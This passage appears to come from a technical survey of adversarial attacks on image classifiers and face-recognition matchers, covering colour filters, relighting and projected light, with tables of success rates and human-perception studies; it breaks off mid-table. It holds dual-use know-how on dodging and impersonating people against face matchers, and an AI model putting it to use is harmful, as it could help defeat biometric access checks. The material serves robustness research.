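Random search needs no knowledge of the target, but it works poorly with many parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared AdvCF with a version that picked its curves at random within the same limit. Even with ten times as many attempts, the random version succeeded much less often. Adding segments widened the gap, because more segments make effective curves harder to find by chance but let a gradient attack change similar brightness values in different ways.

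With 100 gradient steps, AdvCF fooled Inception-V3, another image classifier, on 88.7% of images and took 12 seconds per image. ColorFool succeeded on 60.2% and took 40 seconds for up to 500 random attempts. A norm-bounded attack with a budget of 16 levels succeeded every time, so even the optimised colour filter was weaker than noise when the attacker had full access to the model.

An attacker without the target's gradients can also rely on transfer, building the images on a substitute model. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with ResNet-18 as the substitute. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier got wrong. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a different architecture from the other three.

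| Attack | ResNet-18 (substitute) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| SAE | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 30.4 |
| ACE | 99.4 | 26.0 | 18.3 | 9.1 |
| NCF | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 32.8 |

All the attacks nearly always fool the substitute model, but how well they transfer to other models varies widely. The classifiers also misclassify some unaltered photographs, so the first row serves as a baseline. ACE raises the error of DeiT-S by only about 3 percentage points, while NCF raises it by 27.

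SAE is simpler than ColorFool and ACE, but it transfers better than both to every unseen classifier in the table. Shamsabadi and colleagues also found that it transferred better than ColorFool in their own tests. They attribute this to SAE's large changes across the whole image, including the regions classifiers rely on most. ColorFool leaves some of those regions unchanged because people would notice the difference.

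The filter's strength also matters. Zhao and colleagues report that, with Inception-V3 as the substitute, ACE transferred to ResNet-50 on 16.4% of images. AdvCF, with its loose limit of ε = 16, reached 35.8%, though the two papers may not count successes the same way.

Transfer also depends on the substitute model. ColorFool images built on ResNet-50 fooled the older and less accurate AlexNet 59.2% of the time, but images built on AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 11.4% of the time. An attacker with a weak substitute should therefore expect poor results against a strong target.

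### Why these figures don't carry over to faces

Researchers measured all these success rates before 2025 on object and scene classifiers, many of them designed in the 2010s. The rates show how the methods compare on those models, but they don't predict how often a colour filter would fool a current face matcher.

Classifiers and matchers also have different tasks. An attack on an ImageNet classifier usually counts as a success if the network gives any of 999 wrong labels, some of which belong to very similar objects that may differ partly in colour. A matcher has no such list of similar labels. Impersonation is closer to forcing a classifier to give one particular wrong label, which Zhao and colleagues say is hard to do with colour attacks. They note that cAdv's inventors tried it and got unnatural images with large patches of colour.

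The same filter can be much weaker on a different task. Zhao and colleagues used style-guided AdvCF against a network that rates the aesthetic quality of photographs, trying to make it rate 1,000 high-quality pictures as poor. The filters succeeded on 25.6% of the pictures with one style and 39.3% with another, although the attacker had full access to the network. A noise attack succeeded on every picture, even when it could change each pixel value by only one level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to respond stably to broad colour changes. A face matcher might have learned something similar, because photographs of one person vary in lighting and white balance.

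### What people notice

Designers of colour attacks generally claim that their images look natural. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking online workers which of two altered images they would find more acceptable to share on social media, with the original shown above both. Ten workers judged each of the 222 photographs. They preferred AdvCF to ColorFool in 60.1% of comparisons, but to cAdv in only 32.0%. They also preferred ReColorAdv, the grid-based attack with a limit on pixel changes, to AdvCF in about two-thirds of comparisons.

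These percentages only rank the methods, because people can prefer one of two images and still find both odd. The participants could also compare the images with the original, which viewers normally can't do.

Fazlija and colleagues dealt with both problems in SCOOTER (2025), a study of whether people can tell altered images from genuine ones. They recruited participants through Prolific, a service for online studies, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants had to be fluent in English and report normal colour vision. They then had to pass a test with five colour-vision plates and pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs.

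For SAE, 128 people accepted the invitation, and 74 remained after these tests and further checks for inattention. NCF and cAdv had 61 participants each.

Each participant rated 50 genuine and 50 altered photographs, one at a time and in random order, plus six attention-check images. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The altered images came from attacks on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist noise of up to 4 levels.

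| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

The gaps between the two averages are 2.0 to 2.7 points, about ten times the tolerance of 0.2 or more.

The study reports average ratings rather than the share of altered images that people noticed, but the averages imply a minimum for that share. An average of −1.69 requires at least 84% of the ratings to be negative, even if every negative rating was −2 and all the others were 0. Participants therefore judged NCF's images to be "probably" or "definitely" modified at least 84% of the time. The minimum is also about 84% for cAdv, and about 53% for SAE.

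SAE looks best by this measure, but it fooled the classifier on only one image in seven, and participants saw only those images. It often greyed the picture subtly. NCF tended to spread strong colour over the whole picture, while cAdv added distinct patches.

The results contradict the claim by Yuan and colleagues that NCF's images look very natural. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the original paper may have shown unusually good examples, or that the attacks may have needed stronger colours to fool the noise-resistant classifier. If the second explanation is right, the same methods could be less noticeable against an ordinary model.

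Automated measures of image quality would have been misleading. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such measures into one ranking, NCF came first, although people had rated it the worst of the six attacks in the study. The other three attacks used image-generating networks and also failed the imperceptibility test.

Within each of the three colour attacks, how genuine an image looked was almost uncorrelated with how many of four other classifiers it fooled (correlations were between −0.03 and 0.08). An attacker could in principle discard the most garish images without losing much transfer to other models, though few images might remain.

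SCOOTER measures what people notice when they are looking for alterations. Participants were told that unusual colours count as a modification, and half of the photographs they rated had been attacked. Somebody looking at photographs casually would probably notice less. The participants were also young, with a median age of 29, and used their own screens.

### Why faces are harder to recolour

Neither of these studies was about faces, so the argument that faces are harder to recolour unnoticed rests mainly on what people expect to see. A wall or a car can plausibly be almost any colour, but people's skin varies only within a narrow range that excludes green and blue. Shamsabadi and colleagues list human skin among the things whose colour people are sensitive to, which is why ColorFool doesn't recolour people at all.

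An attack with this rule can change the background of a holiday photograph. But an aligned face image of 112 by 112 pixels contains little except skin, hair, eyes and mouth. ColorFool's segmentation network would presumably label almost all of it as a person, leaving very little for the attack to change.

When a filter applies one rule to the whole image, shifting the colour of the skin generally shifts the teeth and the whites of the eyes too. This can make the filter noticeable, because teeth and eyes give a viewer a rough standard for what white looks like under the light in the picture. Local changes like cAdv's could leave the eyes unchanged, but a patch of odd colour on a cheek would be conspicuous.

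However, people often see faces under coloured light. SCOOTER warned participants that genuine indoor photographs can look yellowish under artificial lighting. A moderate tint over the whole picture may look like the effect of a warm lamp, a badly set camera or, on social media, an ordinary filter. Changing only the lightness, as ALA does, roughly preserves the skin's hue. A stranger also can't know a person's exact skin tone, although a friend might notice a change.

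How much it matters that people notice a colour change depends on whether anyone looks at the image. A person who posts a filtered portrait wants friends to find it acceptable, and a passport applicant needs an official to accept the photograph. Other attacks, such as AdvColor, use coloured light to pass off a printed photograph as a live face. At an unattended door, they can use colours that any onlooker would find strange.

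## Do face matchers use colour at all?

Colour is less useful for telling people apart than for classifying objects such as lemons and limes, because the way a person's skin looks changes with the lighting and the camera. Researchers have therefore asked whether face matchers learn to ignore colour.

### Greyscale copies get nearly the same scores

Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, made greyscale copies of about 127,000 photographs of 26,400 people. Two matchers, an ArcFace model trained mostly on colour images and an unnamed commercial product, each scored pairs of these photographs twice, once in colour and once with both photographs in greyscale. The two scores correlated at about 0.97 for ArcFace and 0.96 for the commercial matcher, and neither version scored consistently higher. The pattern was the same for white and African-American men and women.

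Even with a correlation of 0.97, predicting one score from the other would typically miss by about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation (√(1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.24), and a difference of that size could change the decision for a pair near the threshold. The test also removed colour from both photographs in a pair, whereas an attacker usually changes only one. The system then compares the changed photograph with an embedding of an ordinary colour photograph.

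A second experiment comes closer to that situation. Bhatta and colleagues trained networks from scratch on either 3.9 million colour photographs or greyscale copies of them, then tested all the networks on benchmarks made up mainly of colour photographs. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five benchmarks for networks trained with the ArcFace method. The number in each network's name is roughly its number of layers.

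| Network | Trained on colour | Trained on greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.38 | 96.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28 | 97.19 |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45 | 97.48 |

Only the difference for ResNet-18 is statistically significant. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that small networks are worse at representing complex patterns and so depend more on simple cues such as colour. A ResNet-101 trained without colour photographs recognised people in colour photographs as well as one trained on colour.

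The result is slightly less clear for AdaFace, another training method. On a harder benchmark, at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, the ResNet-101 trained in colour accepted 95.72% of genuine pairs and the one trained in greyscale accepted 95.37%, a small but significant difference.

### What the first layer passes on

The training photographs help explain why matchers make so little use of colour. Bhatta and colleagues took ten photographs each of up to 200 people, averaged the skin colour in each photograph, and checked whether the photograph with the closest average showed the same person. With only a few people in the comparison, it did so more often than chance, but this advantage over chance nearly disappeared as they added people.

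They also looked at the first layer of a ResNet-50 matcher, the only layer that receives the red, green and blue values directly. It has 64 convolution filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image and are unrelated to an attacker's colour filters. After training, about a third of them produced almost no output. Most of the others had similar weights for red, green and blue, so they responded to brightness patterns and only weakly to colour. A few treated the channels differently, including one that seemed to detect spots or lines mainly in red.

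When Bhatta and colleagues limited the first layer to one convolution filter, the network learned weights close to those in the standard greyscale formula. Its average accuracy was 97.25%, compared with 97.28% with all 64 filters. A matcher with this first layer would hardly respond to an attack that changed colour but preserved luma. An ordinary matcher lacks this protection because its few colour-sensitive filters still pass some colour information to later layers.

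### How much a colour filter changes luma

If a matcher responds mainly to luma, a colour filter's effect depends heavily on which channel it changes. The skin colour (200, 150, 120) from the earlier examples has a luma of about 162. Scaling blue by 0.7 reduces luma by only 4, because blue has a weight of 0.11. Scaling green by the same factor reduces luma by about 27.

| Channel scaled by 0.7 | Fall in luma | Fall in the plain average of R, G and B |
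|---|---|---|
| Red | 11% | 13% |
| Green | 16% | 10% |
| Blue | 2% | 8% |

The last column applies to a convolution filter that weights all three channels equally, as many of the 64 roughly do. Such a filter gives blue more weight than the luma formula does, so a matcher that ignores hue could still register a change in blue as a modest change in brightness.

Even the 16% fall in luma may do little harm. On skin of uniform colour, scaling one channel multiplies every pixel's luma by the same factor, much as dimming a white lamp would, so the ratio between a shaded cheek and a lit one stays the same. Ratios change only between parts of the face that differ in colour, and even then the change can be slight. If the lips have the colour (170, 90, 90), their luma is 114, or 71% of the skin's, and the green filter raises that share to 73%.

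### Clipping, contrast and shading

A filter can do more damage by removing differences in brightness. If it multiplies red by 1.4, values of 200 and 185 become 280 and 259. Both exceed the maximum of 255, so software clips them to that value. The red channel then loses the difference between the two pixels, and later processing can't restore it.

Colour curves can weaken shading without clipping. AdvCF allows the steepest segment of a curve to be 16 times as steep as the flattest. If half the segments are as steep as possible and the other half as flat as possible, the flat half keeps only about 12% of its original contrast. If the skin's values in all three channels fall in the flat half, the shading that shows the shape of the nose and cheeks nearly disappears. AdvCF is a colour attack, but it could mislead a matcher this way without using hue.

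Relighting can also add shadows that the stored photograph doesn't have, which no colour filter can do on skin of uniform colour.

### Random colour changes tested on matchers

The closest thing to a direct test is *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ordinary image faults. It applied 20 kinds of fault, each at five strengths, to Labeled Faces in the Wild and measured the accuracy of 19 matchers on 6,000 pairs. Four of the faults change only colour or tone. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. TransFace is a vision transformer.

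| Matcher | Unaltered | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.23 | 98.81 | 98.59 | 98.20 | 84.64 |
| ArcFace | 99.50 | 99.45 | 98.20 | 99.05 | 92.92 |
| AdaFace | 99.83 | 99.81 | 99.70 | 99.73 | 99.10 |
| TransFace | 99.75 | 99.78 | 99.20 | 99.58 | 96.93 |

Shifting the hue lowered ArcFace's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, or 3 pairs in 6,000. The largest drop for any of the 19 matchers was 1.1 points. Reducing contrast lowered FaceNet's accuracy by almost 15 points but AdaFace's by less than 1, so sensitivity to contrast varies widely between matchers.

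The contrast changes were much harsher than the hue changes, however, leaving only 5% to 40% of the original contrast. The hue changes were random shifts of at most about a sixth of the hue scale, and the mildest of the five settings allowed no shift. Turning skin green would take a shift about twice as large as the largest one used. Kang and colleagues also describe applying the faults to the whole dataset, which would alter both photographs in a pair. Their results show that matchers tolerate moderate changes of hue, but give little evidence about extreme ones.

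Kang and colleagues also tested three commercial services, which often failed by rejecting the image, frequently with a message that no face was found. Aliyun's service rejected 35.0% of samples with reduced contrast and 7.6% with shifted hue. Tencent's rejected 4.6% and 0.9% respectively. Aliyun's accuracy on the samples it accepted stayed at 99.8% under both changes, so the weak point was a step before the matcher, probably the face detector. Rejection doesn't help someone who is impersonating another person to get through a door, but it would help someone who wants a search service to miss a photograph. For these services, Kang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each dataset, which may hide a general fall in scores that would matter at a fixed threshold.

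Matchers trained to resist noise lost more accuracy when hue changed. Seven of them lost between 1.2 and 5.9 points, and they started from lower accuracy, between about 85% and 95%. Tolerance of colour changes therefore seems to depend on how a matcher is trained. In object classifiers, by contrast, training against noise gave good protection against the ReColorAdv colour attack.

### Random changes and worst cases

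An attacker can choose a filter rather than use a random one. Experiments with noise show how much this can matter, because someone who tested only random noise would badly underestimate the attack. When Kang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 97 levels, ArcFace still judged 93.2% of pairs correctly on average. In white-box tests by Yang and colleagues, optimised noise of less than 2 levels was typically enough to fool a matcher.

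The gap should be smaller for a filter with only three channel factors, because a few hundred random tries would probably find any effective combination unless it works only within a very narrow range. The gap is likely to be wide for colour curves, as it was on object classifiers.

The greyscale result has a similar limit, because removing all colour is only one of many possible changes, and matchers have often been trained on greyscale images. About 6% of the images in the collection used to train the ArcFace model in the first experiment were already greyscale, and 43% of the people in it had at least one such image. A matcher may therefore have learned to give a person's colour and greyscale photographs similar embeddings without learning to do the same for strong green or violet tints, which are presumably much rarer in photographs from the web.

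One result suggests that matchers tolerate strong tints. The AdvColor attack by Cao and colleagues converts a portrait to greyscale and then scales the three channels, which discards all the original colour. They report that once such an image passes the liveness check with a high quality score, matching it to the person in the portrait is easy. But they searched for tints that mislead the liveness check, so other tints may disrupt the matcher more.

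### A patch that worked better in grey

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from a printed patch worn on the forehead. Its method, GaP, builds the patch from soft elliptical blobs. At each step it tries a batch of random blobs and keeps the one that most reduces ArcFace's similarity score for photographs of the same person. It needs thousands of these scores but no gradients.

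Kaznacheev and colleagues found that a patch of greyscale blobs made ArcFace fail to recognise its wearer in 80.7% of digital tests. When they allowed colour, the attack's success rate fell to 70.1%. Against FaceNet, which they had not used in the search for the patch, it fell from 86.4% to 58.2%. They suggest that fine colour variation has less effect on the features a matcher extracts, or that alignment and normalisation suppress it.

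The fall may be due more to the search than to the matcher. Every greyscale patch is also a permitted colour patch, so a perfect search should do at least as well with colour on the model and photographs used in the search. But this search had to choose three values for each blob's colour instead of one, which makes good blobs harder to find by chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ArcFace ignores colour.

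A patch also covers part of the face and adds new edges and shapes, whereas a colour filter can't draw a shape on plain skin. GaP loses almost all its effect without the strip just above the eyebrows. The greyscale patch still shows that an attacker can defeat a matcher through luma alone, provided they can control where the light and dark areas go.

### Edits that change colour along with other things

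In the *SemanticAdv* attack (2019), a network edits one attribute of a face at a time, and the edit is optimised to mislead the matcher. *SemanticAdv* compares success rates across attributes and concludes that its two face matchers were more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. This result conflicts with the idea that matchers ignore colour, unless the edits changed more than colour.

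That is quite possible, because a network that redraws part of a face can also change its texture and shading. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, found evidence of this side effect in DiffPrivate, a newer attack that uses an image generator. DiffPrivate was much less successful after JPEG compression and similar processing, which mainly remove fine detail. The researchers infer that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible noise along with its visible edits. An edit that appears to change only skin colour could also mislead a matcher through such noise.

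Other recent attacks on matchers don't isolate colour either. *Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists skin colour among the attributes that a written prompt should be able to control, but an image generator redraws the whole face. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) compares impersonation attacks on ten matchers. The attacks include noise, stickers, face masks and attribute edits, but no colour filter. The review of earlier attacks in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers noise, makeup and image generators.

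### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have optimised a colour-only filter against ArcFace, FaceNet, a transformer matcher or a commercial service and measured how often it worked. The methods for doing so exist. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses gradients to search over hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and an experimenter could replace its classification loss with one based on the similarity between two faces. The same experiment could also test a filter that scales each of the three colour channels, the random hue and saturation shifts of *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) and the colour curves of AdvCF.

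The experimenter would start with two photographs of each person, taken on different days, and alter only one. The match threshold would stay at the value set for unaltered photographs, for example at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000. The experimenter would test a random and an optimised version of each filter, and the difference between their results would show how much ordinary robustness tests miss. The experimenter would report results separately for dodging, impersonation and images in which the detector finds no face. People would have to confirm that the filtered photograph still showed the same person.

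To separate hue from luma, the experimenter could convert each filtered photograph that fooled the matcher to greyscale and submit it again. If the matcher still failed, the change in luma was enough to explain the failure. If the matcher was now correct, the attack depended on colour information that it supposedly ignores. A second version of the attack could change colour while keeping every pixel's luma fixed. If that version almost never worked on large matchers, even with full access to their gradients, the claim that they are insensitive to colour would be much better supported than it is now.

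## How does changing the light on a live face mislead a matcher?

Matchers depend mainly on the pattern of light and dark across a face. Moving a lamp changes this pattern without covering the face or altering the skin's hue.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) turned this into an attack in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*. They optimised the lighting on ordinary photographs in software, then tried to reproduce one result with a real lamp.

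### A face as reflectance times shading

The attack starts from the Lambertian model, which treats skin as a perfectly matte surface. The brightness of such a surface depends on the angle at which light reaches it and not on where the camera stands. The model writes a photograph *I* as

*I* = *R* ⊙ *f*(*N*, *L*)

*R* is the reflectance, the share of the light that the skin reflects at each pixel. *N* is the direction the surface faces at each pixel, and *L* describes the light. The function *f* computes the shading from *N* and *L*, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

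*L* consists of nine numbers, the coefficients of the first nine spherical harmonics. These are simple functions of direction that describe broad variations in light. One is constant and represents light arriving equally from all sides. Three vary steadily from left to right, bottom to top and back to front. The other five add slightly finer variation, such as light from both sides with darkness between. Nine are enough for a good approximation because each point on a matte surface collects light from a hemisphere, which averages out finer detail.

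To change the light from *L* to *L′*, the attack multiplies the photograph by the ratio of new to old shading:

*I′* = ( *f*(*N*, *L′*) / *f*(*N*, *L*) ) ⊙ *I*

The skin's reflectance cancels out, so the attacker doesn't have to work out its true colour. Software estimates the shape of the face and the original light from the photograph.

Suppose both cheeks have a green value of 160 and a shading of 0.8. If the new light gives them shadings of 1.0 and 0.4, the ratios of new to old shading are 1.25 and 0.5, and the green values become 200 and 80. The same ratios apply to red and blue, so each cheek keeps its hue unless a value exceeds 255. The lightness filter ALA also leaves hue almost unchanged, but it doesn't account for which way the skin faces.

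### Searching for the most damaging light

The attacker then looks for the light that makes the matcher's embedding φ of the relit photograph least similar to that of the original:

minimise cos( φ(*I′*), φ(*I*) ) subject to ‖*L′* − *L*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε

The search takes ten gradient steps, each moving every lighting coefficient by ε/10 in whichever direction lowers the similarity. No coefficient can therefore change by more than ε in total. This bound applies to the nine coefficients and doesn't directly limit the pixels. The attack is meant for dodging, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test impersonation.

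This search needs a new round of gradient steps for every photograph. Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network that predicts a damaging light in one step. One part of it estimates the original light, a second converts this into the adversarial light, and a third draws the relit face. In the "dynamic" version, the second part also adapts to the individual face. The training loss is

cos( φ(*I′*), φ(*I*) ) + (1/*n*) ‖*I′* − *I*‖<sub>1</sub>

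where *n* is the number of pixels. The second term is the average size of the pixel changes, so a measure of pixel distance returns here as a penalty. If the network works on one brightness channel scaled from 0 to 1, an average change of about 25 levels out of 255 costs 0.1, as much as the attack gains by lowering the cosine by 0.1. The penalty discourages drastic relighting but doesn't forbid it.

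### What the relit photographs did to FaceNet

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA and VGGFace2, two public collections of photographs of named people. For each person, they kept eight photographs as references and relit eight others, then scored every relit photograph against every reference. The table gives their results for FaceNet on CelebA when the attack had full access to the matcher. The third column, 1 minus the AUC, is the share of comparisons in which a pair of photographs of different people scored higher than a pair of the same person. BRISQUE is an automated measure of how unnatural an image looks, and higher scores are worse.

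| Light | AUC | Wrong order (%) | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9965 | 0.35 | 33.5 |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.72 | 34.2 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 0.9506 | 4.9 | 38.1 |
| Optimised, ε = 0.2 | 0.9841 | 1.6 | 34.4 |
| Optimised, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 10.5 | 39.9 |
| Optimised, ε = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 27.6 | 44.7 |
| Predicted by the dynamic network | 0.9633 | 3.7 | 36.9 |

At ε = 0.4, random light has little effect, while optimised light multiplies ranking errors by about 30. Part of the difference is due to strength, since a random draw can land anywhere within the bound, while optimised light can go to its edge. The choice of light also matters. At ε = 0.8, a random coefficient typically moves by about 0.46 (0.8/√3), which is more than the optimised attack is allowed at ε = 0.4, yet random light still does less than half as much damage as that attack.

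Optimised light's advantage over random light looks smaller when the images are of similar quality. Random light at ε = 0.8 has a BRISQUE score of 38.1 and puts 4.9% of comparisons in the wrong order, while optimised light at ε = 0.4 has a score of 39.9 and puts 10.5% in the wrong order. The optimised error rate is about twice the random one, rather than thirty times. Zhang and colleagues also describe the random baseline as rendered with the shading ratio in one passage and with a neural relighting network in another, so some of the difference may come from the rendering.

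Image quality drops substantially at ε = 0.8, where NIQE, another automated measure on which higher is worse, rises from 4.23 to 5.70. The shading ratio may contribute to this, because it becomes very large where the original shading was close to zero, which amplifies noise in the dark parts of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the images, and automated measures of this kind misjudged the colour attacks that Fazlija and colleagues studied, so we can't tell from the BRISQUE and NIQE scores whether the faces look natural.

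The AUC also doesn't reflect a general fall in scores, which matters when the matcher uses a fixed threshold. At ε = 0.1 the optimised attack lowered the AUC only to 0.9946, but the false reject rate, which the results don't include, could have worsened much more.

Zhang and colleagues also mapped which changes of light did the most harm. The damaging directions clustered in a few places when the budget was small and spread out as it grew. The gradient search tended to produce light from one recognisable direction, while the prediction network produced more complicated patterns.

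### Transfer to other matchers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether photographs relit to mislead FaceNet would mislead other matchers. The table gives the AUC of FaceNet, ArcFace and a third matcher, CosFace, on the same relit CelebA photographs.

| Light | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9965 | 0.9459 | 0.9613 |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.9258 | 0.9424 |
| Optimised, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 | 0.8486 |
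| Optimised, ε = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 | 0.7328 |
| Predicted by the dynamic network | 0.9633 | 0.8527 | 0.8668 |

At ε = 0.4 the AUC falls by about 0.10 on FaceNet and by 0.11 on each of the other matchers, so nearly all the effect transfers, which is unusual for an adversarial attack. Light that defeats FaceNet may be hard for matchers in general because it hides or distorts the same features for all of them.

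However, the two target matchers were weak even on unaltered photographs. FaceNet, the oldest of the three matchers, scored far better than ArcFace on these photographs, which suggests a poorly trained copy of ArcFace or a mismatch in how the software cropped the faces. The network's light lowered ArcFace's AUC by 0.093, nearly three times as much as it lowered FaceNet's, even though the network had trained against FaceNet. A stronger matcher might resist much better, as AdaFace did when Kang and colleagues reduced the contrast of photographs.

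The pattern is similar on VGGFace2, where FaceNet's AUC falls from 0.9736 to 0.8339 at ε = 0.4. The AUC of 0.9455 published for ArcFace on this dataset, under random light at ε = 0.4, is almost certainly a misprint, because the same matcher scored 0.8664 on unaltered photographs, 0.8604 at ε = 0.2 and 0.7890 at ε = 0.8. A value of 0.8455 would fit the series.

### One volunteer and a real lamp

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues photographed a volunteer under natural light, calculated an adversarial light for that photograph and moved a motorised lamp until the light on the face resembled it. They then took a new photograph and used FaceNet to compare it with a reference photograph of the volunteer.

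| Photograph | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.7099 |
| Relit in software | 0.3107 |
| Relit with the lamp | 0.5896 |

The lamp lowered the similarity by 0.12 and the software simulation lowered it by 0.40, so the real light had about 30% of the simulated effect. Whether either counts as dodging depends on the threshold. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018), which describes an infrared attack on the same matcher, used a threshold that corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.38. At that threshold, FaceNet would reject the software version but still recognise the volunteer under the lamp.

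The test covered one person and one calculated light, which is too little to tell how typical the 30% is. Small differences in pose and expression between two photographs of the same person also change the similarity, even under the same light. Zhang and colleagues present the test as evidence that the light is reproducible and do not explain the gap.

The most likely cause is that a single lamp can't produce the calculated light. Three numbers describe a lamp's light, two for direction and one for strength, but the search could vary nine. The formula allows combinations that no single lamp can produce, including some that require negative light from some direction. A lamp can also only add to the light already in the room. The matching procedure used the location of the brightest simulated light and the spread of the bright area, which leaves much of the nine-number description unmatched.

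Real faces also break the model's assumptions. In the model, the shading at a pixel depends only on which way the skin faces there, so the nose casts no shadow on the cheek. The model also treats skin as perfectly matte, but oily skin shines. Errors in the estimated shape of the face could matter even more, because a gradient search tends to exploit whatever lowers the score. If a wrongly estimated edge beside the nose produces a false line of shading that misleads FaceNet, the search will strengthen that line, even though a real lamp won't produce it.

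The camera may also undo part of the change. Automatic exposure compensates for a brighter or darker scene, and other processing may brighten shadows. To separate these causes, an experimenter could measure the light the lamp produced and use the software to relight the original photograph again with those measurements. A similarity near 0.59 would suggest the lamp was the cause, while a much lower one would point to the rendering or the camera.

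Other attacks on live faces have the same problem. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to conceal identity, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) conclude that physical attacks succeed much less often in realistic capture unless their designers model the camera. The largest test of this gap used face paint rather than light. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) compared simulated paint with real paint on 20 people in 1,120 photographs. The simulation overestimated the effect but generally ranked the patterns and the matchers in the right order. If that holds for light too, software results are a fair guide to which matchers are most sensitive, but not to how often a real lamp would work.

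### Relighting combined with noise

The most detailed newer work on adversarial relighting targets face-swapping models, which put one person's face (the source) into a picture of another person. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present AIR, an attack meant to protect people's photographs from such use. AIR is relevant to matchers because a face-swapping model contains a network that extracts the identity of the source face, much as a matcher does. If that network produces a misleading embedding, the swapped picture no longer resembles the source.

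AIR relights the photograph with a neural network controlled by nine lighting coefficients. It then adds norm-bounded noise of at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. It fixes two of the coefficients to avoid poor overall illumination and penalises the other seven when they leave the range found in ordinary portraits. AIR searches for changes that lower the similarity scores from eight versions of ArcFace at once, and it never uses a face-swapping model.

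Lyu and colleagues count a success when the source is no longer the closest match to the swapped face among 1,000 people. The success rates below are for MegaGAN, one of five face-swapping models they tested.

| Change to the source photograph | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.016 |
| Noise, up to 5 levels | 0.444 |
| Noise, up to 13 levels | 0.628 |
| Relighting | 0.536 |
| Relighting and noise, up to 5 levels | 0.796 |

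Relighting alone was a more effective attack than the weaker noise but less effective than the stronger noise. Combining relighting with noise was more effective than using either alone. Lyu and colleagues prove that the combination can produce images that neither relighting nor noise can produce alone, as Laidlaw and Feizi did for colour changes.

Adding noise to the relighting could also make the attack less successful. AIR normally smooths the noise gradients by blending each pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours, over a wider area in rough parts of the image than in smooth ones. Without this smoothing, the combined attack's success rate dropped to 0.163, far below that of relighting alone. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a search over a few lighting numbers is smoother and less likely to get stuck at a poor solution.

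AIR succeeded between 69.9% and 97.0% of the time across the five models. The rate was highest on DiffSwap, where the swapped face failed to match its source 44.8% of the time even without an attack. When Lyu and colleagues penalised unusual light ten times as heavily, the success rate on MegaGAN fell from 79.6% to 66.5%, so the attack relies partly on light that is rare in portraits.

They also asked 72 people to rate visible artefacts on a scale from 1 to 5. AIR's images got a 4 or 5 in 34.5% of ratings, compared with 7.4% for unaltered photographs and 61.1% and 74.1% for two rival attacks. AIR's rate is too high to call its changes imperceptible, though the question was about artefacts, and Lyu and colleagues regard a change of illumination as acceptable in itself.

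AIR is evidence that software relighting transfers to networks the attacker has never seen. Its scores are for the swapped face, so they don't show that a matcher would fail to recognise the relit photograph itself. The experiments also didn't use a real lamp.

### Writing a pattern with a projector

Wei and colleagues distinguish adversarial illumination, which resembles a natural change of lighting, from projected perturbations, which cast a designed pattern onto the face. A projector can brighten one small patch of skin without changing the skin around it, so the attacker controls far more than nine numbers. This kind of attack resembles noise more than a colour filter.

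In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) calculate a pattern Δ*x* to add to a photograph of the attacker's face, subject to ‖Δ*x*‖<sub>p</sub> ≤ ε, and then project it onto the face. Because people move, the method optimises the pattern on the photograph together with an average of shifted, rotated and rescaled copies. The attack is therefore mathematically norm-bounded, although the light on the face is plainly visible.

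They tested it on 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. The attackers had full access to FaceNet and to SphereFace, another open matcher. For a commercial system, they used patterns calculated on FaceNet and relied on the attack transferring. The threshold was set for a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Goal | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
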